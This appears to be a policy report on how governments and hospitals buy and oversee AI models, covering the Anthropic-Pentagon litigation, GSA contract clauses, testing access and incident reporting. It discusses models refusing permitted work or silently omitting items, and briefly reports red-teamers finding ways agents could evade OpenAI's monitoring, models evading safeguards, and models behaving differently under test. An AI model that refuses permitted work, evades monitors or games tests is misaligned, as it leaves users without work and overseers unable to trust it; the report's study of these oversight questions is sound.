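On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. On March 3, Defense Secretary Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk to national security. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have wound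 down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The Pentagon instead invoked a rarely used law on supply chain security.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts. It won an early ruling in California on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war.

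On August 27, the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. She found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation and called the government's record "slim." *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier. The government may not use powers outside the disputed deal to punish a company for refusing its terms and criticizing it in public.

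The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology industry group that opposes the ruling, explains the reasoning. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system in order to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that these words require ill intent. The majority held that "manipulate" can mean to control skillfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. On that reading, whether a supplier poses a supply chain risk depends on what it does, regardless of its reasons.

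Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contract restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

Both readings have merit. A system that stops in the middle of an operation does the same damage whether the supplier acted from malice or principle. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, defends the ruling by arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. But a restriction written openly into a contract fits poorly alongside sabotage and malicious code. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's own words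 point to different threats from the ones the majority identified using a dictionary. The Pentagon could also have protected its operations by changing suppliers, which it was already doing.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still open on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the panel upheld stands until the full court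 acts.

Civilian agencies can still buy Claude. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that on October 27 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a 40% discount for federal agencies, with no minimum purchase.

### The suppliers that replaced Claude

In May 2026, the Pentagon made agreements with other suppliers for lawful operational use of their models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that by September 10 about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Claude, including all the work on the Maven targeting system. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. A senior official's impressions of his own department's decision can't replace a comparison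 of the models on the same tasks.

Michael also said that, apart from the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. Any supplier might fall behind its competitors, leaving the military with a weaker product. This is a good reason to have several suppliers even if none of them ever refuses anything.

Even a broad agreement on lawful use doesn't guarantee that the model will answer every request the agreement allows. If a supplier has trained its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, for example, the model may also refuse to summarize a report of a chemical attack.

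### The government-wide contract clause

GSA ran into this problem when it tried to write one AI clause for the contracts it manages. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed the government to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have required that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. But GSA added that this requirement did not oblige anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

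A supplier could follow that draft by removing a filter that sits outside the model, but it could do much less about a refusal that comes from the weights. The law firm Ward & Berry notes in *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that developers build safety mechanisms into a model during training, which makes them hard to separate from the rest of it. The draft also left "discretionary policies" undefined, so a refusal to help design a nerve agent might be a policy, a safety feature or both.

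GSA published the draft on March 6, three days after Hegseth's designation of Anthropic. Industry immediately raised objections, including to the unlimited license, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The second draft, in June, dropped that license. The new draft limited the government to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

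The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the clause as a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own acquisition rules that works as policy until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. GSA has not given dates for that rulemaking. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts.

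Will's account of the final text doesn't mention any return of the lawful-purpose license. It does say that the government may suspend its own use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. It also says that the contractor must report, within seven days, any material change that significantly weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioral limits. This reporting requirement suggests that the government regards some of a supplier's restrictions as part of what it is paying for.

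When the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley. A supplier therefore can't use the usage rules on its website to take back something the clause grants. The intelligence staff would normally get this protection only by buying through GSA. The hospital could copy the language into its own contract if the supplier agreed.

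### The argument against a supplier's veto

The policy in Memorandum 11 rests on the argument that whoever is accountable for an operation must control the tools used in it. A supplier that can veto a use takes that control away, so by this reasoning nobody can have justified confidence in a tool while its supplier holds a veto.

Commanders have never had unlimited use of their tools. Directive 3000.09 already limits how they use autonomous weapons, and they remain responsible for what they do within those limits. Accountability should still come with control, since it would be unfair to blame a commander for missing a warning if the summary never arrived because a company had closed the account.

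A defender of the memorandum would reply that those limits come from inside the chain of command, which answers to elected leaders, and that nobody elected the supplier. This serious objection is about legitimacy more than assurance. It gives the government a reason to reject a company's terms and buy from someone else. The objection is strongest when only one company can do the job, because that company's terms then start to work like public policy.

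Whether a supplier's veto takes control away from the buyer depends on what the supplier can do. A contract that forbids use in autonomous weapons doesn't stop anything by itself. The staff knows about the restriction before signing, and it doesn't affect their nightly summary of reports. A refusal built into the model is worse in one respect, because it can block permitted work without warning. If the model declines to process one report in 60 and the summary doesn't mention the omission, the commander won't know that a report is missing. A shutdown stops all use of the model. If the supplier instead changes the model without telling the staff, they end up using a system that nobody has tested.

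The Pentagon could answer that a contractual limit can lead to a shutdown. Suppose the staff uses the summaries to help plan a drone strike, and the supplier decides that this breaks the rule on weapons and ends the contract. The staff would lose its tool because the two sides disagreed about how to define a term in that rule.

That is a real danger, but the contract can separate the limit from the penalty for breaking it. It could let the supplier object, seek damages or decline to renew, but require the supplier to keep the service running for 180 days. It could also use the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, so that both sides mean the same thing by the term.

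Another reason assurance doesn't rule out every veto is that a supplier sees its model fail for many customers and may discover a fault that no single buyer would find, such as confusing towns with similar names. If the supplier forbids using the model to locate targets for that reason, the restriction gives buyers information about the model's safety.

Lawful use is also much broader than tested use, so a license for all lawful purposes permits many uses without providing evidence that the model performs them well. For example, an analyst may lawfully ask the summarizing application to rank buildings as targets, even though nobody has measured how well it does so. The White House seems to accept the distinction between lawful and tested use, since the same memorandum calls for AI "optimized for their intended use" and for rigorous testing.

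The best reply is that a supplier's knowledge justifies a duty to warn, but the buyer should still make the decision. The supplier should disclose the confusion over town names, and the senior intelligence officer should decide what to do about it. Militaries already work this way when they ground aircraft after a manufacturer reports a faulty part. The reply is mostly right, provided that someone reads the warning and has the time and expertise to act on it. The Pentagon's central test office has 30 civilians left, so that isn't guaranteed. If nobody has tested a dangerous use, a firm limit may be safer until someone tests it.

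Some restrictions have nothing to do with reliability. A supplier might refuse to support mass surveillance precisely because its model would be very good at it. Evidence about performance can't settle whether the supplier should be free to refuse. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in the memorandum. People who share that worry will see more value in a supplier's refusal than people who trust the government's own lawyers and courts.

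So the argument supports a narrower rule than a ban on every veto. A supplier shouldn't be able to shut down or secretly change a model that troops are relying on, but limits that both sides define and accept before the purchase are compatible with assurance, and some improve it.

### How medicine divides the power

A medical device company can limit its product to certain uses and recall it if it proves dangerous, either by correcting devices in place or by removing them. People don't generally regard this as interfering with medicine. A hospital would be alarmed to learn that the maker of an infusion pump had found a dosing fault but had no power to act.

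This is less opposed to the Pentagon's position than it first appears. The maker of a cleared device cannot stop a doctor from using it off-label, and the FDA oversees recalls and can question the company's account of the hazard.

Few of these arrangements come with a hosted general-purpose model. Its supplier may ban a medical use because of a known hazard, fear of lawsuits, or a wish to avoid FDA regulation. It may withdraw the model because its computers are more profitable running a newer one. Regulators don't normally check the reason. A hospital that treats every restriction as a safety finding will sometimes be following a decision the supplier made for legal reasons.

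The medical example supports letting suppliers withdraw a dangerous product and requiring them to explain why. It offers much less support for letting them withdraw a working product over a disagreement with the customer.

Medical devices are also easier to recall when there is a substitute. Removing one brand of glucose meter is inconvenient if the pharmacy stocks four others, but removing the only working ventilator from a bedside could kill the patient, so the hospital would need a replacement in place first. Military planners worry about cases like the ventilator, although many military uses of AI, such as filling out travel forms, are closer to the glucose meter.

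### What each buyer should ask for

The two buyers differ mainly in what happens when the model stops. If the discharge tool becomes unavailable at noon, nurses write the instructions themselves. If that takes 15 minutes longer per patient, 40 discharges require an extra ten hours of nursing that day. That is a lot of extra work, but it is safer than continuing to use a model that doubles doses. If the summarizing application becomes unavailable during a crisis, analysts may be unable to read every report before the commander has to act.

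| Supplier's power | Intelligence staff | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid a use in the contract | Accept if the limit is narrow, defined and agreed in advance | Accept, but ask whether the reason is a known hazard |
| Train the model to refuse requests | Test on realistic reports, and make the application flag every refusal | Test on real records, including those with opioids |
| Suspend the model | Allow only with the government's approval | Allow for a stated safety hazard, with immediate notice |
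| Change the model without notice | Refuse | Refuse |

If the model runs on the supplier's computers, neither buyer can enforce the last row by contract alone, so both also need the change monitoring described earlier. The staff has more to lose from a shutdown than the hospital does, so it has more reason to run its own copy of the model.

A second supplier is the more practical protection for most buyers. If one model is unavailable on 1% of nights, the staff goes without a summary three or four times a year. If the staff can switch to a second model that is also unavailable on 1% of nights, and the two fail independently, both will be down on one night in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The failures won't be independent if both models run on the same cloud, or if both suppliers object to the same use.

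The staff would also need to run the 299 test cases on the backup model, with instructions adjusted to suit it, and repeat the test when either model changes. Without that testing, a contract with a second company would protect the staff from a shutdown but leave them relying on an unfamiliar model at a critical time.

The hospital may decide that trained nurses are a good enough backup. If so, it should keep them in practice, perhaps by having them write the instructions without the tool one day a month. Whichever backup they choose, both buyers need to be able to turn the model off themselves, because a risk owner who finds a dangerous fault shouldn't have to wait for the supplier to agree. The final GSA clause gives federal customers the right to stop using a model at any time, and the hospital should ask for the same right without a penalty.

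## What the buyer may inspect

A risk owner can stop using a faulty model only after learning about the fault, and the supplier holds most of the evidence. The supplier's staff know what went into the training data, which tests the model failed, and which problems they ran out of time to fix. The Pentagon's testers, the FDA and an ordinary customer have very different rights to see that evidence.

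### What military testers can ask for

Military testers have the broadest access, at least under written policy. The Department of Defense's AI testing manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires program managers to ensure that testers can see a model's training data and technical specifications. Program managers must also work with the developer to give testers the trained model and the necessary data rights.

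Most of this has to come through the contract, so testers help the program manager decide what to ask for. The manual's list includes:

- the developer's computing environment, and the network it uses to keep track of versions
- the training and validation data
- the model's architecture and trained parameters, which are its weights
- the training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's performance results
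- documents on the system's safety, its hardware and software, and its expected performance on the mission

Suppose the developer of the summarizing application reports that it keeps 99% of the important reports. Testers who have the training data can check whether the model had already seen the test reports. If they have the weights, they can rerun the model and see if they get the same figure. Training records might reveal that the developer tried 40 versions and published the best result. The safety documents would show whether anyone had thought about an enemy planting false reports.

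The manual binds the Pentagon's staff but not its suppliers. If a program office signs a contract without these terms, testers have to negotiate later, when the supplier has less reason to agree. The Pentagon has had this problem with weapons, and GAO says missing data rights reduced readiness and raised maintenance costs. The manual also excludes generative AI, so it doesn't require a program office buying a frontier model to ask for these terms. If the office did ask, a supplier that considers its weights its most valuable secret would probably refuse.

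### What the FDA can inspect

The FDA's access comes from federal law, so the agency doesn't have to negotiate for it. A company seeking marketing authorization sends the agency a confidential file. For AI software, the file normally contains a design description, a hazard analysis, test results, and a description of the training and test data. The FDA doesn't usually get the weights or the training data themselves, though its reviewers can ask for more. Federal law forbids them to disclose trade secrets.

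Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets inspectors enter a device factory at reasonable times, once they have shown their credentials and a written notice. They can go through design records, complaints, failed tests and corrections. If a company refuses to let them in, its devices become illegal to sell. A quality regulation in force since February 2, 2026 ended an exemption that had kept internal audits and supplier audits out of routine inspections.

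Inspection helps catch selective reporting, which reviewers have trouble spotting in a written file. An inspector who reads the test records may find failures that the company left out of the file. But the FDA can't visit every company often, and a dishonest company might not have recorded the failures.

These powers seldom reach a frontier model's supplier. If the hospital's discharge tool isn't a medical device, the FDA has nothing to inspect. If it is, the quality regulation applies to the maker of the finished device and exempts makers of components. The device maker has to evaluate its suppliers, so an inspector could ask for its file on the model's supplier. That file may contain little more than public documents. The master files the FDA is considering would give the agency a more direct source of information.

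### What comes with a frontier model

The buyer of a hosted model usually gets a system card, usage terms and security attestations. A system card is the supplier's report on the model, and typically describes the training in general terms, gives test scores, and discusses the hazards the supplier looked for. The usage terms set out what customers may do. A security attestation, such as a SOC 2 report, is an outside auditor's opinion on the company's data safeguards, including its controls on who can log in to its servers.

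| Evidence | Military testers, under the manual | FDA | Buyer of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data itself | A description | A general summary |
| Weights | Yes | Not normally | No |
| Training methods | Enough detail to check the developer's results | A description | A general summary |
| Developer's test results | Yes, with the means to repeat them | Yes, with the underlying records on inspection | The scores the supplier publishes |
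| Hazards | Safety documents | Hazard analysis | The supplier's summary |
| Access to the developer's systems or premises | If the contract provides it | Yes, by law | Rarely |

The hospital can run the model on its own patients' records as often as it can afford to, which gives it one advantage over an FDA reviewer, who normally works from the manufacturer's results.

### What federal agencies must request

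Federal agencies have some help from two memoranda by the White House Office of Management and Budget. One of them, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from September 30, 2025, and older contracts that they renew or extend after that date.

Agencies must test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. Their contracts must also let them keep testing afterward, for example every quarter or twice a year. The supplier must give the agency the access and time it needs for an independent evaluation. The agency must test with data it defines itself, which should resemble real use and not be available to the supplier.

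That is close to the Pentagon's rule on withheld test data, but the budget office doesn't define "access." The testing terms don't mention weights or training data, so a supplier could argue that an ordinary account with a generous usage limit is enough. It is also difficult to keep test data from the supplier when the model runs on the supplier's computers. The memorandum suggests that agencies consider testing on their own networks, and it prohibits suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without explicit consent.

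An agency may let the supplier do the testing if the agency monitors it closely and asks for enough detail to verify or reproduce the results where practicable. The contract must describe the supplier's test procedures. It can't stop the agency from sharing the methods or results internally, but it could still stop the agency from telling outsiders, such as a hospital, that the model failed.

M-26-04, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), deals specifically with large language models. It carries out President Trump's order on "Preventing Woke AI," which requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request at least four things from the seller:

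- an acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

This minimum is easy to meet, because a general email inbox satisfies the last item and large suppliers already publish most of the others. A hospital can therefore download much of what a federal agency has to request.

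An agency can ask for more if it thinks its planned use calls for it:

- **Training and filters.** The supplier can explain what it did to make answers factual, what hidden instructions the model receives, and which kinds of output its filters block. It can also describe its red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), any development work abroad, and any changes it made to satisfy foreign regulators.
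- **Evaluations.** These include bias tests and their methods, and scores for accuracy and honesty on ambiguous and straightforward questions.
- **Customer controls.** The agency can ask about tools for adding its own instructions, comparing models, and making a model cite its sources.
- **Changes by a reseller.** A company that didn't develop the model can disclose any filters, instructions or further training it has added.

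The hospital would benefit from copying the request about filters and hidden instructions. It might learn from the answer that the model tends to refuse drafts containing opioid doses, and it would have a baseline for comparison after an update.

The budget office wants these extra requests to focus on the two principles. It also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring suppliers to disclose sensitive technical data such as weights. The Pentagon's manual, by contrast, tells testers to seek such data. An agency can use the documents more broadly to compare offers if the solicitation says so. When it buys through a reseller, what it gets depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

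Neither M-25-22 nor M-26-04 applies to national security systems, which include systems used for intelligence work, commanding military forces or handling classified information. M-25-22 also exempts the intelligence agencies. The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to apply M-26-04 to national security systems where practicable, and points to the separate military and intelligence policies that govern those systems.

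The intelligence staff's application runs on a classified network, so neither memorandum requires the staff to request anything. A military office that buys the same model to fill out travel forms generally has to request all four items. This makes little sense, because an error in the intelligence application could do more harm than an error on a travel form. The Pentagon's testing manual doesn't supply the missing requirement.

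### The Pentagon's October 2026 guidance

On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent buyers instructions for applying M-26-04. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates. The office that needs the model uses the first to select which documents to require. The second contains instructions to bidders on what to submit, and the third contains contract terms. Buyers must comply with the White House rules but can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. The Department of Energy (2026) gave its own contracting officers similar guidance in May.

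The templates should help an office that would otherwise forget to ask for evidence, because someone now has to record a choice. But the choice is about truthfulness and neutrality, so a supplier could submit every document without showing that its model can summarize intelligence reports.

A careful buyer could use the guidance's truthfulness principle, which requires models to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The intelligence staff needs this when two reports disagree, so it could ask bidders for results on contradictory sources. The exemption doesn't prevent the staff from using the templates voluntarily.

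The buyer may not find much help with inspection. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, says the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who oversees responsible use of AI across the department, faces workforce and collaboration problems. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose more to the Pentagon. They would have to describe their security measures, say who has access to their models' weights, and report past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete. These disclosures would go well beyond the minimum in M-26-04, but they mostly concern security,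 and hospitals would have no right to them.

### Reading a system card

A system card is most useful for ruling a model out. If the card reports weak results in Spanish, the hospital can drop its plan for a Spanish version before paying to test it. The hospital can also use the card to decide which hazards to test for. The usage terms are also worth reading carefully. If they require a qualified professional to review medical output, the supplier is warning customers not to rely on unreviewed drafts.

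A good score on a card is much harder to use. Suppose a card reports that the model copies 99.5% of facts correctly from long documents. If a patient takes 12 medicines and the errors are independent, the chance that a draft gets all 12 right is 0.995¹², or about 94%. At 40 discharges a day, two or three drafts would contain a mistake. That is about one in 17, while someone who read "99.5%" might have expected one in 200.

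The real rate could be lower, because errors may cluster in a few difficult records, or higher, because hospital records are messier than most benchmark documents. The hospital can't tell which from the card. The supplier also chose which tests to report, and may have run them with different filters or settings from the ones the hospital gets.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

A buyer as large as the Pentagon can negotiate for more than a system card. In 2025, it gave OpenAI a prototype "other transaction agreement" worth up to $200 million, DefenseScoop reported. GAO has found that such agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts.

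A lawsuit made parts of the agreement public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, about the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One document lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines mission models as models for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates."

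The status of that document is in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls it an early draft and says it rejected the language on refusals. The Pentagon says the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted the statement. A later version, dated February 27, 2026, has the same heading about testing, but the government redacted all the text under it.

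The heading shows that testing is part of the work, but not what the pass marks are or whether the Pentagon's own testers can run the models independently. Since testing is among OpenAI's deliverables, the company probably does at least some of it, which would make it closer to developmental than to operational testing. The word "refinement" suggests that OpenAI changes its models in response to the results, so a fair retest would need new cases.

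A low refusal rate would help the intelligence staff, but a model can fail in other ways. It can accept all 60 reports and still leave one out of the summary, and a model trained to answer nearly everything might guess when it should indicate that the sources conflict.

All four companies also agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and to forecast the risks of future models. In return, they may receive military benchmark datasets. These datasets could improve the models, as long as the Pentagon holds back other data for its own tests. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report their own products' risks creates a conflict of interest. For that reason, the Pentagon shouldn't rely on these briefings alone, though they could help its testers decide where to look.

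The February version has a section called "System Oversight," which the government also redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but those companies' agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet released, may have one. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* mentions a planned working group of AI companies, cloud providers and Pentagon officials. It might be a good place to raise a problem, but membership doesn't give anyone a right to inspect a model.

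Other buyers can't copy the terms of the Pentagon's agreement because they can't read them. If the Pentagon did negotiate strong testing rights, publishing that part of the agreement would help every smaller agency that wants the same rights.

### Why agencies don't always use the access they have

Better access wouldn't solve every problem. GAO's April 2026 report on AI purchases describes a Department of Veterans Affairs system that helps assess benefits claims. Officials struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise. They also found that the department's standard security language didn't adequately protect veterans' information, and had to work on new terms.

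The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool, since retired, that assessed disaster damage from aerial images. Its officials noticed that the model had trouble telling types of dwellings apart, and expected it to be less accurate in regions missing from its training images. They told the supplier but did not document the problems. FEMA then kept the supplier for another 12 months, and colleagues elsewhere using the same contract might not have known about the problems. FEMA had also failed to get certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so it couldn't share the model's output with state and federal partners.

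The officials discovered the problem with dwellings by using the tool. They didn't need the model's weights, and a one-page note would have preserved what they learned. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined systematically collected such lessons, but all four agreed to start.

Some teams did better. Officials on the Maven program gave several AI companies small contracts and tested their products before making larger commitments. The General Services Administration runs the same tests on the leading models in its chatbot platform, USAi, and tracks the results over time to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Both approaches need only ordinary access and people who know what to measure.

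### Evaluators inside the companies

A buyer that can't inspect a supplier might rely on an outside evaluator that can. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights.

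OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners represent a government agency with legal powers to demand records and order changes. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and Anthropic can presumably withdraw it.

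Still, evaluators with this kind of access can find things that customers would miss. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR reported on a three-week test of the system that OpenAI used in July 2026 to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways an agent could evade the system. They also learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

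That is good evidence that inside access can lead a company to fix something. But an evaluator who studies whether agents escape monitoring won't learn how often a model leaves a blood thinner out of discharge instructions.

Redactions and delays also make these reports less useful to a buyer. If the hospital has 60 days to approve a replacement model, a report that appears on day 90 is too late. The hospital also can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contains a trade secret or describes the filter that blocks opioid doses.

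### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They made the promise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind.) Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

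On that schedule, the companies will choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor who starts early may be able to check only whether a company follows its own procedures, which could be poor. The auditor also has a commercial reason to keep the client happy. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work to detailed standards and answer to regulators.

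As of early December 2026, it isn't clear how much of the auditors' work buyers will see. The accord is voluntary, so a hospital that wants an audit report will have to ask for it in its contract.

Such audits could become useful if they worked like security attestations. In those, the supplier pays the auditor, but the auditor applies published criteria, and customers can usually read the report if they agree to keep it confidential. This could work for some claims about AI models, such as that the supplier tests every new version before release or keeps customers' test questions out of its training data. An auditor could check these claims against the supplier's records, and every customer could use the results.

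### What a hospital or small agency can rely on

Outside reports can therefore replace some of the inspection that a small buyer can't do, but only for questions about the supplier or the model in general.

| Question | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|
| Does the supplier train on our test questions? | An auditor with access to company records |
| Does the model behave differently when it recognizes a test? | An embedded evaluator |
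| Which outputs do the filters block? | The supplier, with a check by the buyer |
| How often does a draft omit a medicine? | The buyer |

Before relying on a report, the hospital should find out which version of the model it covers, because a report on last spring's version may describe a model the hospital can no longer buy. The hospital should also ask whether the supplier limited what the evaluators could examine and whether they saw everything they requested.

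Small agencies can also use the work of larger ones. They could ask the General Services Administration (GSA) for its USAi test results, which would at least help them choose between models. GSA was supposed to build an online repository where agencies could share contract terms and lessons about AI. The repository will be of limited use until agencies start writing those lessons down.

Private hospitals have no such repository, but they could pool their own tests. If ten hospitals used the same version of a model with the same instructions, and each checked 300 drafts without finding a missing medicine, the 3,000 results together would be just enough to support a claim that the failure rate across the group is below 0.1%. A hospital with unusual records could still have a higher rate. Each hospital would need a contract that lets it share its results.

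## Monitoring and incident reports after purchase

Even a test with 3,000 clean drafts covers only the patients, staff and model that the ten hospitals had at the time. After that, buyers learn about failures mostly from the people who encounter them. Someone has to decide which failures to report, to whom and how quickly, and medical device law has detailed rules for this.

### Deaths, injuries and malfunctions

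Under the FDA's Medical Device Reporting rules, a manufacturer must report when it becomes aware of information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

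| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days after learning of it |
| Manufacturer | Event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

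Suppose a vendor sells a version of the discharge tool that counts as a medical device. The tool doubles a dose, and the patient ends up in intensive care. The hospital has about two weeks to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 days to tell the FDA, so the agency might not hear about the injury for about 44 days.

If a nurse catches the doubled dose, the hospital doesn't have to report it, but may. The manufacturer would have to report the same near miss, but only if it heard about it. The system therefore depends on hospitals' voluntary reports for warnings that come before a patient is harmed.

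The rules also cover events that involve user error or poor labeling, so a vendor can't ignore an injury just because the nurse should have read the draft more carefully. A hospital that built the regulated tool itself probably has the manufacturer's duties.

### Corrections, recalls and complaints

A company that corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a health risk must generally tell the FDA within ten working days of starting. A software patch can count as a correction. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes, and Class I covers products that have a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Most recalls are voluntary, but the agency can order one.

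Hosted software is easier to correct than an infusion pump because the supplier can update every customer overnight. But the update doesn't correct discharge instructions that patients have already taken home. If a fault doubled some doses for four weeks, the hospital would have to search 1,120 discharges to find the affected patients. It could do that quickly only if it had kept each draft and recorded which model version wrote it.

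The quality system rules in force since February 2, 2026, incorporate ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems. They require manufacturers to gather feedback from use, evaluate complaints, look for causes, and check that their corrections worked, even before anyone files an injury report. A manufacturer would have to evaluate a complaint that drafts sometimes drop the last item on a long medicine list, even if no patient had been harmed.

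A general-purpose chatbot may have a thumbs-down button, which also collects complaints. But these rules don't require its supplier to investigate those complaints unless the supplier is a device manufacturer.

### Measuring a device in use

Incident reports count some of the failures but not the successes, so they can't give a failure rate. In January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA recommended that companies describe their monitoring plan when they apply for authorization if they rely on monitoring to control a risk. The plan would cover how the company collects data, detects a change in performance and responds.

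In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in the real world. It noted that performance can change with clinical practice, patients, data inputs and users' behavior. It asked which measures to use, where to get the data, and what should trigger a closer look, and was particularly interested in methods that clinics already use at scale. The request suggests that the FDA had not settled on a method. It was not guidance and created no duties.

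The hardest part of monitoring is finding out what the right answer was. A company can compare a sepsis alarm with patients' later diagnoses only after doctors have made them, and the alarm may have changed the outcome by prompting treatment. Someone has to compare the discharge tool's draft with the patient's record, which is slow but can be done the same day.

### How much the reports miss

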